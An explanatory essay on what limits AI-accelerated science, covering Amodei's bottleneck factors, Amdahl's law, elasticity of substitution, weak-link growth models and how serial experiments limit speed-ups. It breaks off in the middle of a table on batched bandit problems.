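# Marginal returns to intelligence: what limits AI-accelerated science, and how the limits change over time

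## The question: how much does more intelligence help science?

The marginal returns to intelligence are the extra output a task yields when more or better thinking goes into it and everything else stays fixed. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do for health, science and prosperity. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience. He borrowed the idea from economists, who speak of the marginal returns to labour, land or capital. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little.

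An air force with 100 planes and 60 pilots can fly 60 planes at once. Each additional pilot puts one more plane in the air, up to the hundredth. The 101st adds nothing, however good he is, because there is no plane left for him to fly. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes the other more useful, as with planes and pilots. The bottleneck is the input that limits output at a given moment, which here is pilots at first and planes once there are 100 pilots.

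Scientists also depend on complements to their thinking, such as cells that grow, telescope time, patients willing to enter a trial, and permission to run it. If AI makes thinking cheap, fast and abundant, these complements become the bottleneck. More intelligence can partly make up for a shortage of most of them. For example, a cleverer astronomer can get more out of the same night at the telescope. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another.

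### Amodei's framework

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system, probably similar in form to today's large language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can do whatever a person can do from a computer, including ordering materials and telling laboratory staff which experiments to run, and it can work alone for days or weeks on one task. It has no body, though it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He based the speed figure on the AI systems of 2024, which by his estimate read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in about 20 seconds.

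Amodei wrote that such a system might arrive as early as 2026 or might take much longer. He then set the timing aside to focus on the five to ten years after it arrives. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he expected such a system within a year or two.

Amodei thinks two views of what powerful AI would do are wrong. The first is that superior intelligence would build on itself and solve every scientific and engineering problem within seconds or days, which believers call the Singularity. He answers that building hardware and running biological experiments take time no matter who is in charge. The second is that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because technological progress is already saturated or because real-world data and social factors set its rate. He credits the economist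 Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds the view. He replies, from judgement rather than measurement, that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make drastically faster progress, provided they can act in the world as well as analyse it.

Amodei thinks the truth is somewhere in between and varies by field. He guesses at five factors that limit or complement intelligence. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, people take time to answer, and many experiments must be run in sequence because each builds on the last. A project such as curing cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't shorten. Another factor is the need for data. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few accelerator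 results to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

His next factor is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies pulling on one another by gravity, small errors compound until prediction fails, and even an enormous increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly further ahead. Constraints from humans include laws, clinical trial requirements, and people's reluctance to change their habits. He cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as working technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back. The last factor is physical laws, such as the speed of light limit and the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

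These categories overlap. Amodei describes physical law as a starker version of the speed limit, and he finds that slow experiments, poor data and complexity are all related in biology. For example, a drug that acts on a complex metabolism gives ambiguous results, so researchers need more and longer experiments. The list is therefore more useful as a set of things to check in a given field than as five separate quantities to add up.

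Amodei also expects the other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he thinks it will increasingly "route around" them over the years, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, building instruments to collect missing data, or improving how clinical trials work. Only physical laws would remain absolute limits. His forecast that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 depends on the other limits weakening over time, as does the question he wants people to get used to asking: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

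### Faster, more numerous or better

"More intelligence" can mean that the same mind thinks faster, that more minds are at work, or that the thinking itself is better. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Amodei's powerful AI has all three advantages, but they help in different ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person thinking at ten times normal speed finds it about ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would.

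Suppose a laboratory team grows cells under different conditions to find out why a treatment fails. Each round takes two days of planning, fourteen days for the cells to grow and two days of analysis. The team needs five rounds and plans each one from the results of the one before, so the project takes 90 days.

If the researchers think ten times faster, planning and analysis shrink from four days a round to less than half a day, but the cells still take fourteen. The project now lasts 72 days, and with infinitely fast thinking it would last 70. If ten teams instead work at ordinary speed on separate projects, each with its own set of equipment, they finish ten projects in 90 days. Without the extra equipment, the additional teams can't run their experiments. If the researchers think better rather than faster, and choose experiments that teach them in three rounds what would have taken five,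 they finish in 54 days with no extra staff.

Two terms from computing distinguish these effects. Latency is the time from starting one experiment or project to having its result, and throughput is the number of experiments or projects finished per year. The ten teams multiplied throughput by ten but left latency at 90 days, while the other two changes shortened latency by a fifth and two fifths. A patient waiting for this particular treatment benefits only from shorter latency, but a health service waiting for treatments in general also benefits from higher throughput. Amodei uses the same distinction in biology, where he expects experiments to keep a certain latency but thinks many could run in parallel.

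*Superintelligence 5* also suggests that a single mind of comparable speed can do anything a group can do at least as well, because it loses no time communicating. In the laboratory, this holds only if the single mind also has the group's equipment. Quality is harder to reason about than speed or number because it has no unit, so it is not clear what it would mean for a researcher to be ten times better. Yet better thinking shortened the project the most in the example above.

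### Earlier statements by Kelly and Yudkowsky

Sixteen years before Amodei's essay, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that thinking alone would not be enough. *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, criticised a scenario from the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with smarter-than-human AI. In the scenario, an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how artificial proteins fold in a few hours more, and emails rush orders to laboratories that synthesise peptides. Two days later, it receives the ingredients of its first nanomachine by courier. Kelly wrote that if such an AI appeared on 12 February 2045, not much would happen the next day.

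Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." He argued that nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading everything published about cells, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet, and the experiments that would produce it take days, months or years. He also argued that having an AI simulate the cell would not remove this delay. A simulation may run much faster than a real cell, but somebody has to test it against real cells, and those tests can't go faster than the cells' own processes.

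Kelly gives no numbers, and in places he claims too much. He says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would know nothing new without a collider, but they might well find something new in data from existing colliders. On the main point he is more moderate than his title suggests, since he grants that an AI could speed up science and hopes that the rate of discovery will be "significantly accelerated". Both he and Amodei deny that results could come at once. They disagree about how large the acceleration could be, and the argument that experiments take time cannot settle that without estimates of how many experiments are needed and how long they take.

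*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines a related question, the return on "cognitive reinvestment", in which an AI improves its own hardware and algorithms and then uses the improved mind to look for further improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the institute Kelly had criticised, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, where the reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. Below one, the reaction dies out. Slightly above one it grows slowly, and far above one it explodes. Even a high return on self-improvement would not establish how soon a cancer biologist will get her results. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but in a footnote he predicts that the effect on the rest of science will be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence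 will limit it.

Yudkowsky's report also compares scientific fields by how much they are limited by equipment or by the speed of human thought. He places high-energy physics and some branches of astronomy at one end, since accelerators and space telescopes are expensive and slow to build. He suggests that doubling every astronomer's thinking speed would help little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. Theoretical mathematics is at the other end, where the speed of human thought was almost the only limit in 2013. For the fields in between, he proposes checking whether laboratories close at night. Particle accelerators keep running while their operators sleep, but most laboratories close, and he infers that most fields are limited more by researchers than by instruments.

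The test is clever, but it proves less than he concludes, because an experiment can keep running in a closed building. Cells in a culture keep growing overnight, so the biologist in the earlier example could go home every evening for two weeks without delaying her project.

Yudkowsky also anticipated Amodei's claim about time. He argued that people have little reason to build faster instruments while their own thinking is slow, and that investment would flow to instruments if they became the limit. He conceded that new instruments take far longer to build than new algorithms, so fast minds could spend a while waiting. But he thought that if an AI could predict protein structures by pure thinking, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. The AI system AlphaFold has since met part of that condition by predicting the structures of many proteins well, and molecular nanotechnology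 has not followed. This counts somewhat against him, but it is not a clean test, because AlphaFold is a narrow program that learned from structures laboratories had already measured, and Yudkowsky had a general superintelligence in mind.

Yudkowsky was pessimistic about the value of adding more minds, at least human ones. He observed that the number of scientists had grown vastly since 1970 while the rate of real progress seemed to have stayed about the same, and that an extra decade seemed to help a field far more than extra people. He admitted that he was judging most of the fields from a great distance. His most vivid example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov played more than fifty thousand people, who chose their moves by majority vote, with about five thousand voting on a typical move. The crowd played much better than its best individual members but still lost after 62 moves.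 Yudkowsky accepted that the example is considerably weaker because Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions.

There are two possible explanations for why large numbers of scientists add little to progress. One is that discoveries must build on one another, which would also limit millions of AI copies. The other is that people communicate slowly, guard their status and sit on committees, problems the copies may largely escape. Yudkowsky thought the second explanation more plausible, but he had no data that could separate the two.

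### The scientific loop

Arguments of this kind are easier to follow with the steps of scientific work laid out. Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, divides the work into eight steps (DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*). Six are enough to show where the limits fall:

1. Read: gather the existing literature and evidence.
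2. Hypothesise: propose explanations, or candidates such as a molecule or a material.
3. Design: plan an experiment, observation or simulation that could test them, and write whatever software it needs.
4. Run: carry out the plan.
5. Analyse: work out what happened and compare the competing explanations.
6. Validate: decide which claims the evidence supports, and how firmly, so that other people can build on them.

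The order is only approximate. A failed experiment may expose a flaw in the design and send researchers back one step, and a surprising result may send them back to the literature. Each time, they have to repeat the steps in between.

An AI that thinks faster speeds up reading, hypothesising, designing and analysing almost in proportion. It doesn't speed up running experiments in the same way when they involve cells, patients or telescopes. In the cell laboratory, running the experiment took fourteen of the eighteen days in every round, and faster thinking didn't shorten that time. DeBardeleben points out that in pure mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, the entire loop can run on a computer, without physical experiments. Much of validation is reasoning, which an AI can do, but it sometimes requires a measurement that nobody has made, and then the researchers have to go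 back to step four and wait.

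## How scarce inputs cap the gain from more intelligence

In the cell laboratory, even infinitely fast thinking only cut the project from 90 days to 70, because the cells still had to grow. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described a similar limit in 1967. Adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that several processors can share, and the rest takes as long as before. This limit, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any job in which some steps get faster and others don't.

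### Amdahl's law

Suppose thinking takes a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If thinking takes 40% of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the project runs 1/(0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56 times faster. Even instantaneous thinking would make it only 1/0.6 = 1.67 times faster, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold speedup, and going from there to instantaneous thinking makes the project only another 7% faster.

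Faster thinking alone can make a project ten times faster only if thinking takes up at least 90% of the project's time. In the cell laboratory, it took up 22%. Amodei's forecast for biology amounts to a tenfold speed-up, which laboratories like this one can't reach unless something besides the speed of thinking also changes. He expects that it will.

The law describes how long one project with a fixed list of steps takes, so it leaves out any gain from running more projects at once or choosing better experiments. If better choices halve the number of experiments needed, experiments take 30% of the original project time instead of 60%, and instantaneous thinking then makes the project 3.33 times as fast instead of 1.67.

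### When one input can partly replace another

Economists describe this kind of replacement with a production function, a formula for the output that given amounts of inputs can yield. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With intelligence I and all other inputs X, it reads:

Y = [aI^ρ + (1 − a)X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of intelligence, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.5 and intelligence becomes 10% cheaper relative to the other inputs, users raise the ratio of intelligence to those inputs by about 5%. At σ = 0 they can't substitute one input for another at all, as with planes and pilots. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

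The table shows output after intelligence, I, increases tenfold and a hundredfold from 1, with a = 0.5 and X held at 1. At I = 1, output is 1 for every value of σ.

| σ | Output at I = 10 | Output at I = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

In the row for σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/I + 0.5). At I = 10, output is 1/0.55, or about 1.82. As I grows, 0.5/I approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5 = 2. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and Y = (0.5√I + 0.5)², which grows without limit as I grows.

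The formula for σ = 0.5 is also Amdahl's law, with a in place of p and I in place of s. A value of 0.5 therefore describes a project in which thinking and experiments alternate and neither can replace the other. Below 0.5, extra intelligence helps less than the time it saves would suggest. Above 0.5, extra intelligence replaces some of the scarce input, for instance when a careful analysis makes a repeat experiment unnecessary.

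When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows. That leaves a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × X, which depends on the weight a, on σ and on the amount of X, but not on intelligence.

The marginal return to intelligence, which economists also call its marginal product, comes from differentiating Y with respect to I. Write S for the expression in square brackets, so that Y = S^(1/ρ). The chain rule gives:

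dY/dI = (1/ρ) × S^(1/ρ − 1) × aρI^(ρ − 1)

The two factors of ρ cancel, and S^(1/ρ − 1) equals Y^(1 − ρ). Since 1 − ρ is the same as 1/σ, the result is:

dY/dI = a(Y/I)^(1/σ)

When σ is below 1, Y stays under its ceiling while I keeps growing, so Y/I falls towards zero and the marginal product falls with it. At σ = 0.5, the marginal product is 0.5 at I = 1, about 0.017 at I = 10 and 0.0002 at I = 100. At σ = 1 it also falls towards zero, but slowly enough for output to grow without limit. At σ = 2 it falls too, but never below 0.25. Diminishing returns appear in every row of the table, so a forecaster who observes them can't conclude that a ceiling exists.

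Near the ceiling, output grows only as fast as X. At σ = 0.5 and I = 100, doubling intelligence raises output from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling X raises it to 3.92. If a field's intelligence doubles every few months and its laboratories and instruments grow by 3% a year, its output eventually grows by about 3% a year. The marginal product of the scarce input also rises almost fourfold in this example, from 0.5 to 1.96, which gives people more reason to build more of it.

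### Intelligence and physical work

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the CES function to a whole economy. They hoped to trace the dispute over AI's effect on growth to different assumptions about the function's parameters. They argue that AI experts who expect explosive growth treat intelligence and physical work as substitutes, whereas economists who expect a mild effect treat them as complements.

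The model has two sectors. The intelligence sector contains the tasks that a worker could do remotely. The physical sector contains the rest, including surgery and classroom teaching, which take a lot of thought but must be done in person. Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital, which is AI in the intelligence sector and machines or buildings in the physical sector. Workers move between sectors until wages are equal. A CES function with σ = 0.6 combines the two sectors' output.

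When σ is below 1 and physical output is fixed, the marginal product of intelligence falls towards zero as intelligence increases. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. They explain it using effectors, a term from robotics and neuroscience for physical things that act on the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. A smarter operator wastes fewer of the shovel's movements, but once none are wasted, more intelligence can't increase the amount of earth the shovel moves in an hour.

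In the simulations, AI then takes over every task in the intelligence sector within five years. If σ is 0.6 and the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off, even though the stock keeps doubling. If σ is 1.33 and the stock doubles every two years, wages dip before the takeover is complete and then rise without limit. The simulations hold physical inputs fixed, which is reasonable for a few years because capital and population grow slowly compared with AI. In the United States, capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and the population now grows by less than 1% a year.

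The value of σ is the weakest part of the calibration. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured substitution between the physical and intelligence sectors. They borrow 0.6 from estimates of how readily American manufacturers substitute capital for labour, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. But much factory labour is physical, so it resembles intelligence only loosely.

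The model puts 30% of workers in the physical sector because a government survey found that about that share need their feet or legs for the job. It uses returns to scale of 0.94 in the intelligence sector, a figure from a study of professional services. The weight of the physical sector, 0.2, is instead chosen to illustrate a case in which wages rise and then fall.

The ceiling depends heavily on the weight given to physical output. If both sectors start at one unit and physical output stays there, a weight of 0.2 with σ = 0.6 puts the ceiling at about 11 times the starting output. Kording and Marinescu also try weights of 0.1 and 0.35, which put it at about 32 and 5 times. Their model is a good account of how saturation works, but it can't be used to estimate how close saturation is.

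There is some evidence that saturation is already visible. At its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, information technology added no more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, although computers were improving far faster. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time. Among the highest earners, measured cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. These findings are compatible with a ceiling, but the first two could equally reflect slow adoption, and the chatbots were much weaker than today's systems. The third compares people with other people, so it is weak evidence about a mind outside the human range.

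### Weak links

A two-sector division is crude, since most products need many different tasks. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of production, failure at one task can ruin the value of all the others. The model is named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made the seals brittle. Economists call an essential task a weak link when its low output caps total output, however well the other tasks go.

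*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents a weak-link model of the American economy, in which production requires a fixed set of tasks. A CES function combines the tasks with an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.3, so doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. Within each task, people and machines can fully replace each other, and machines take over when they become cheaper. Even if machines did all but one of the tasks infinitely well, the remaining task would keep total output finite.

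Jones and Tonetti defend σ = 0.3 in two ways. First, a survey of many estimates puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 on average, and two recent studies put it at 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than this, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. Second, they look at the share of income that computers earn, since σ determines whether an input's share falls or rises as the input becomes more abundant. In the CES example, a tenfold increase in intelligence reduces its share from 50% to 9% if σ = 0.5, but raises it to 76% if σ = 2. Computers' share of American business income rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. The evidence from computers is more persuasive here, because a computer at least processes information.

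They also use the model to ask how much past growth came from automation. They measure growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that more workers and more capital don't explain. It averaged 1.2% a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023. They split it like this:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

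Jones and Tonetti find that the baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that affects productivity, was roughly zero, at −0.1% a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital earned 35% of income. Nearly all productivity growth therefore came from machines improving at tasks they had already taken over. Handing a task to a machine adds nothing at first, since firms switch when the costs are equal. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving at the task and a person would not have. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth.

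To get these results, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what fraction of tasks machines did in each decade. No such data existed, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, they asked the tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks that people could in principle do and that firms already needed in 1950, and then to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in various years. They averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

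The two economists call this a "heroic measurement". In their robustness checks, halving ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of takeover shrinks the machines' advantage in private business from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The share of growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 also depends on σ. It is 57% with σ = 0.1 and 134% with σ = 0.5, where a figure above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. Their general finding that machines improve faster than people is plausible on other grounds, but the exact size of the gap is not well established.

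### From infinite software to explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti first work out what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks earn a share s of national income, output rises by a factor of:

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%, or by less with σ = 0.3. They then assume that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. With σ = 0.3, output rises by about 18%.

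With σ = 0.5 the same change would raise output by 50%, and with σ = 0.75 by 238%. At 0.6, the value Kording and Marinescu use, the gain is 84%. The two pairs of economists draw on overlapping estimates of how capital replaces labour, but they choose different values of σ, which is enough to change the gain from modest to very large. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on a more recent essay by Jones, reports a gain of 19% when cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure with σ = 0.2.

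These calculations leave out a possible feedback loop: AI could speed up research, which would improve the machines and let them take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti include this loop in a second model, where part of each year's output pays for research that produces ideas for better machines. They also assume that ideas get harder to find, so that doubling the stock of ideas makes the next one four times as expensive.

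They run this model with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, so that date is only the point where the equations stop being usable.

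Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly ideas feed back into the production of more ideas. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number that is roughly:

Φ = [people's rate of improvement + takeover rate/(1 − σ)] / growth rate of output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles down if it is below 1. For private business, the rates are 0.5%, 1.7% and 3%, and Φ is just under 1. For the computer industry, Φ is about 2. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3 and nothing else changed, Φ for private business would be about 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even in this slower case. With σ at 0.3, private-business growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but so slowly that it has barely begun to accelerate by 2075. The conclusion that weak links delay the acceleration for decades is therefore more robust than any conclusion about where growth ends up.

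The figures have also changed from draft to draft. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the machines' advantage at 5 percentage points or more across industries, but by March they had lowered this to 3. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk the two gave in February, reports a 75-year delay before explosive growth. In the March draft's fast case, growth explodes within 40 years. Jones's slides from 1 May show a fast case that reaches 13% growth, up from just under 10% about a month earlier. Jones and Tonetti warn in both written drafts that the numbers may change.

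### The case for a faster takeover

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI. He was responding to an early draft, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040, but most of his points also apply to the later draft. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks because that is most profitable. The CES example supports him, since the scarce input became almost four times as valuable at the margin.

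Coey also points out that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no "digital workers" whose numbers grow with investment and who could replace slowly growing human labour. The model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, so it leaves out the possibility that AI makes people better at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti also fit their parameters to decades of data from before capable AI. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, ideas may no longer get harder to find as quickly as they did in that period. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than modelling them, and he gives no growth forecast of his own.

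Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fast case. His main complaint is about the pace of automation, because the 2% a year comes from data that end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of task. Jones and Tonetti list jobs they think people will keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey thinks machines will be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires, mainly because he expects general-purpose robots by then.

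McCluskey says that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and he doesn't argue for a particular higher value. He is right that if machines can do every task, investment can expand all of them together, and the shortage of people stops limiting growth. But σ applies to any scarce input. He expects energy to be among the next limits, and output would then depend on how fast the energy supply grows and how well other inputs can replace it.

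His evidence for fast automation is also uneven. He relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown very quickly. He infers that physical work will follow the same path, but cites only two papers on robot dexterity to support this.

Jones answers such arguments mostly with history. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Someone in 1970 who correctly predicted the fall in the price of computing could easily have also predicted a growth explosion, which did not happen. He adds that self-driving cars are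 still spreading more than twenty years after the early races for driverless vehicles.

History is good evidence about technologies that took over only some tasks, but weaker evidence about one that might take over nearly all of them, because in Jones and Tonetti's own model the last few tasks make the largest difference. Jones agrees that growth could accelerate a great deal once machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. He and McCluskey disagree mostly about when machines will be able to do the remaining physical work, and better estimates of σ from past data won't settle that.

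### Using these numbers for science

The elasticities in this debate come from whole economies and large industries, not from science, and measure how firms adjust their mix of machines and workers when prices change. Neither pair of economists measured the extent to which better thinking can replace experiments. The closest direct estimates concern AI research, where the inputs are researchers and computing power. Jones and Tonetti don't model research as a separate activity. In their simulations, research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so machines take over research tasks at the same pace as all other tasks.

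This could mislead in either direction. σ might be higher in science than in manufacturing, because scientists can often redesign a study to avoid a scarce input, which a car manufacturer can't do with steel. It might also be lower, because the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's economy are tasks that people do slowly and a good robot could take over, while some delays in science would remain. Even if a robot tended the cells in the laboratory all night, they would still take fourteen days to grow. If McCluskey is right about robots, they would still raise the number of experiments far more than they would shorten each one. A single value for all of science would also average over fields as different as particle physics and pure mathematics.

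For a particular project, the time shares in Amdahl's law are easier to measure than σ, because a laboratory can record how much of its time it spends thinking. If the weight of thinking is 40%, the CES formula caps output at 1.24 times its present level with σ = 0.3, 1.67 times with σ = 0.5 and 2.15 times with σ = 0.6. These caps assume that the supply of other inputs stays fixed and that σ doesn't rise as researchers find new methods.

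## Experiments that must be done one after another

The cell laboratory can't finish in under 70 days, because its cells need fourteen days in each of five rounds. Five is the project's serial depth, the number of rounds that must follow one another because each depends on the result of the last. If planning and analysis take no time, the shortest possible project lasts roughly:

minimum time = serial depth × latency of one round

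If the rounds differ in length, the minimum is the sum of the waits along the longest chain of dependent experiments.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies Amdahl's law to a three-year project with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of waiting for biological processes. It assumes that a very advanced AI makes the thinking and writing 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster. The project then takes 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and waiting rises from 8% of the total time to 83%. The result depends mostly on the 3 months of waiting, which is an illustrative figure. If waiting took up 9 of the 12 laboratory months, the project would take 9.4 months and the speed-up would be less than fourfold.

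The factor of 25 is also generous. It comes from the upper range of published speed-ups, many of them for single tasks. Seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers surveyed for the paper thought it too high for running experiments. Some of the published figures measure throughput. For example, one automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, sixteen at a time. Hebenstreit and colleagues count this as about 40 times faster than a chemist who needs half a day for each experiment. But each batch took about four and a half hours, so a chemist waiting for one particular result would have saved little time.

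### How long one experiment takes

Fast-growing human cells in a dish divide about once a day, since each cell has to copy its DNA and grow before it splits. A thousandfold increase takes ten divisions, or about ten days. A biologist can shorten the wait by starting with more cells or using a measurement that needs fewer, but she can't make the cells divide much faster.

Laboratory mice usually live two to three years. Researchers testing whether a drug extends lifespan must wait for the mice to age and die, which takes about three years if treatment starts soon after birth and somewhat less if it starts in middle age.

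Evolution experiments can take decades. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, and the experiment has continued for more than thirty years. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh food, where it grows a hundredfold before the food runs out. This daily growth amounts to about 6.6 generations, so 10,000 generations take a little over four years. One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but this took more than 30,000 generations. Growing more populations might have produced such a change sooner, but no population would have reached its 30,000th generation any faster, because each generation grows from the one before it.

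Large engineering tests can also take years. To find out how an airliner's structure wears, engineers use hydraulic jacks to bend a complete airframe through tens of thousands of simulated flights, which typically takes two years or more. They already leave out the uneventful hours of cruising, so the length of the test depends on how many times the structure must bend and how fast the jacks can bend it realistically. Testing a second airframe alongside the first wouldn't halve the time, because the cracks have to build up in one structure.

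People and institutions also cause delays. For example, Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval. These delays add to latency whenever the next round of experiments can't start without approval, but biology doesn't determine how long they last.

### Buying time with parallel experiments

Researchers can often reduce serial depth by running more experiments in each round. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of a million possible doses of a compound that works, and every dose above it also works. Each experiment tests one dose and takes three months.

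If she tests one dose at a time, she starts in the middle. If that dose works, the threshold is in the lower half, and otherwise it is in the upper half. Each round halves the number of candidates, and since 2²⁰ is just over a million, she needs 20 rounds, or five years. If she runs nine experiments in parallel, evenly spaced doses divide the range into ten parts. Each round then leaves a tenth of the candidates, so she needs six rounds. With 999 experiments in parallel, she needs two. In general, k parallel experiments divide the range into k + 1 parts, and r rounds are enough if (k + 1)^r is at least a million.

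| Experiments per round | Rounds | Time | Total experiments | Extra experiments per month saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 years | 20 | – |
| 9 | 6 | 18 months | 54 | 0.8 |
| 999 | 2 | 6 months | 1,998 | 162 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 3 months | 999,999 | 332,667 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Each of the first 42 months saved requires less than one extra experiment, but each of the last three requires about a third of a million. The number rises so steeply because halving the number of rounds requires squaring k + 1. Most of the experiments in a large round are also unnecessary. Once the chemist knows that dose 500,000 works, she learns nothing from a test of dose 700,000, but in a parallel round she has already run it. Even if AI makes thinking plentiful, each of these experiments still needs its own equipment and materials.

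### When a few rounds are enough

Statisticians study a related problem called the multi-armed bandit. In one version, a doctor has two treatments and T patients, and doesn't know which treatment is better. Each patient's result depends partly on chance. Trying each treatment on many patients teaches her more, but it also gives many of them the worse one. Her regret is the expected benefit lost compared with giving everyone the better treatment from the start.

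If she sees each result before treating the next patient, the best achievable regret in the worst case is about √T. For a million patients, this is about 1,000 lost successes. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, asked how much worse she does if she must treat patients in M batches and sees the results only between batches. The best achievable worst-case regret is then about:

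T^(1/(2 − 2^(1 − M)))

For a million patients, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives the following figures.

| Batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
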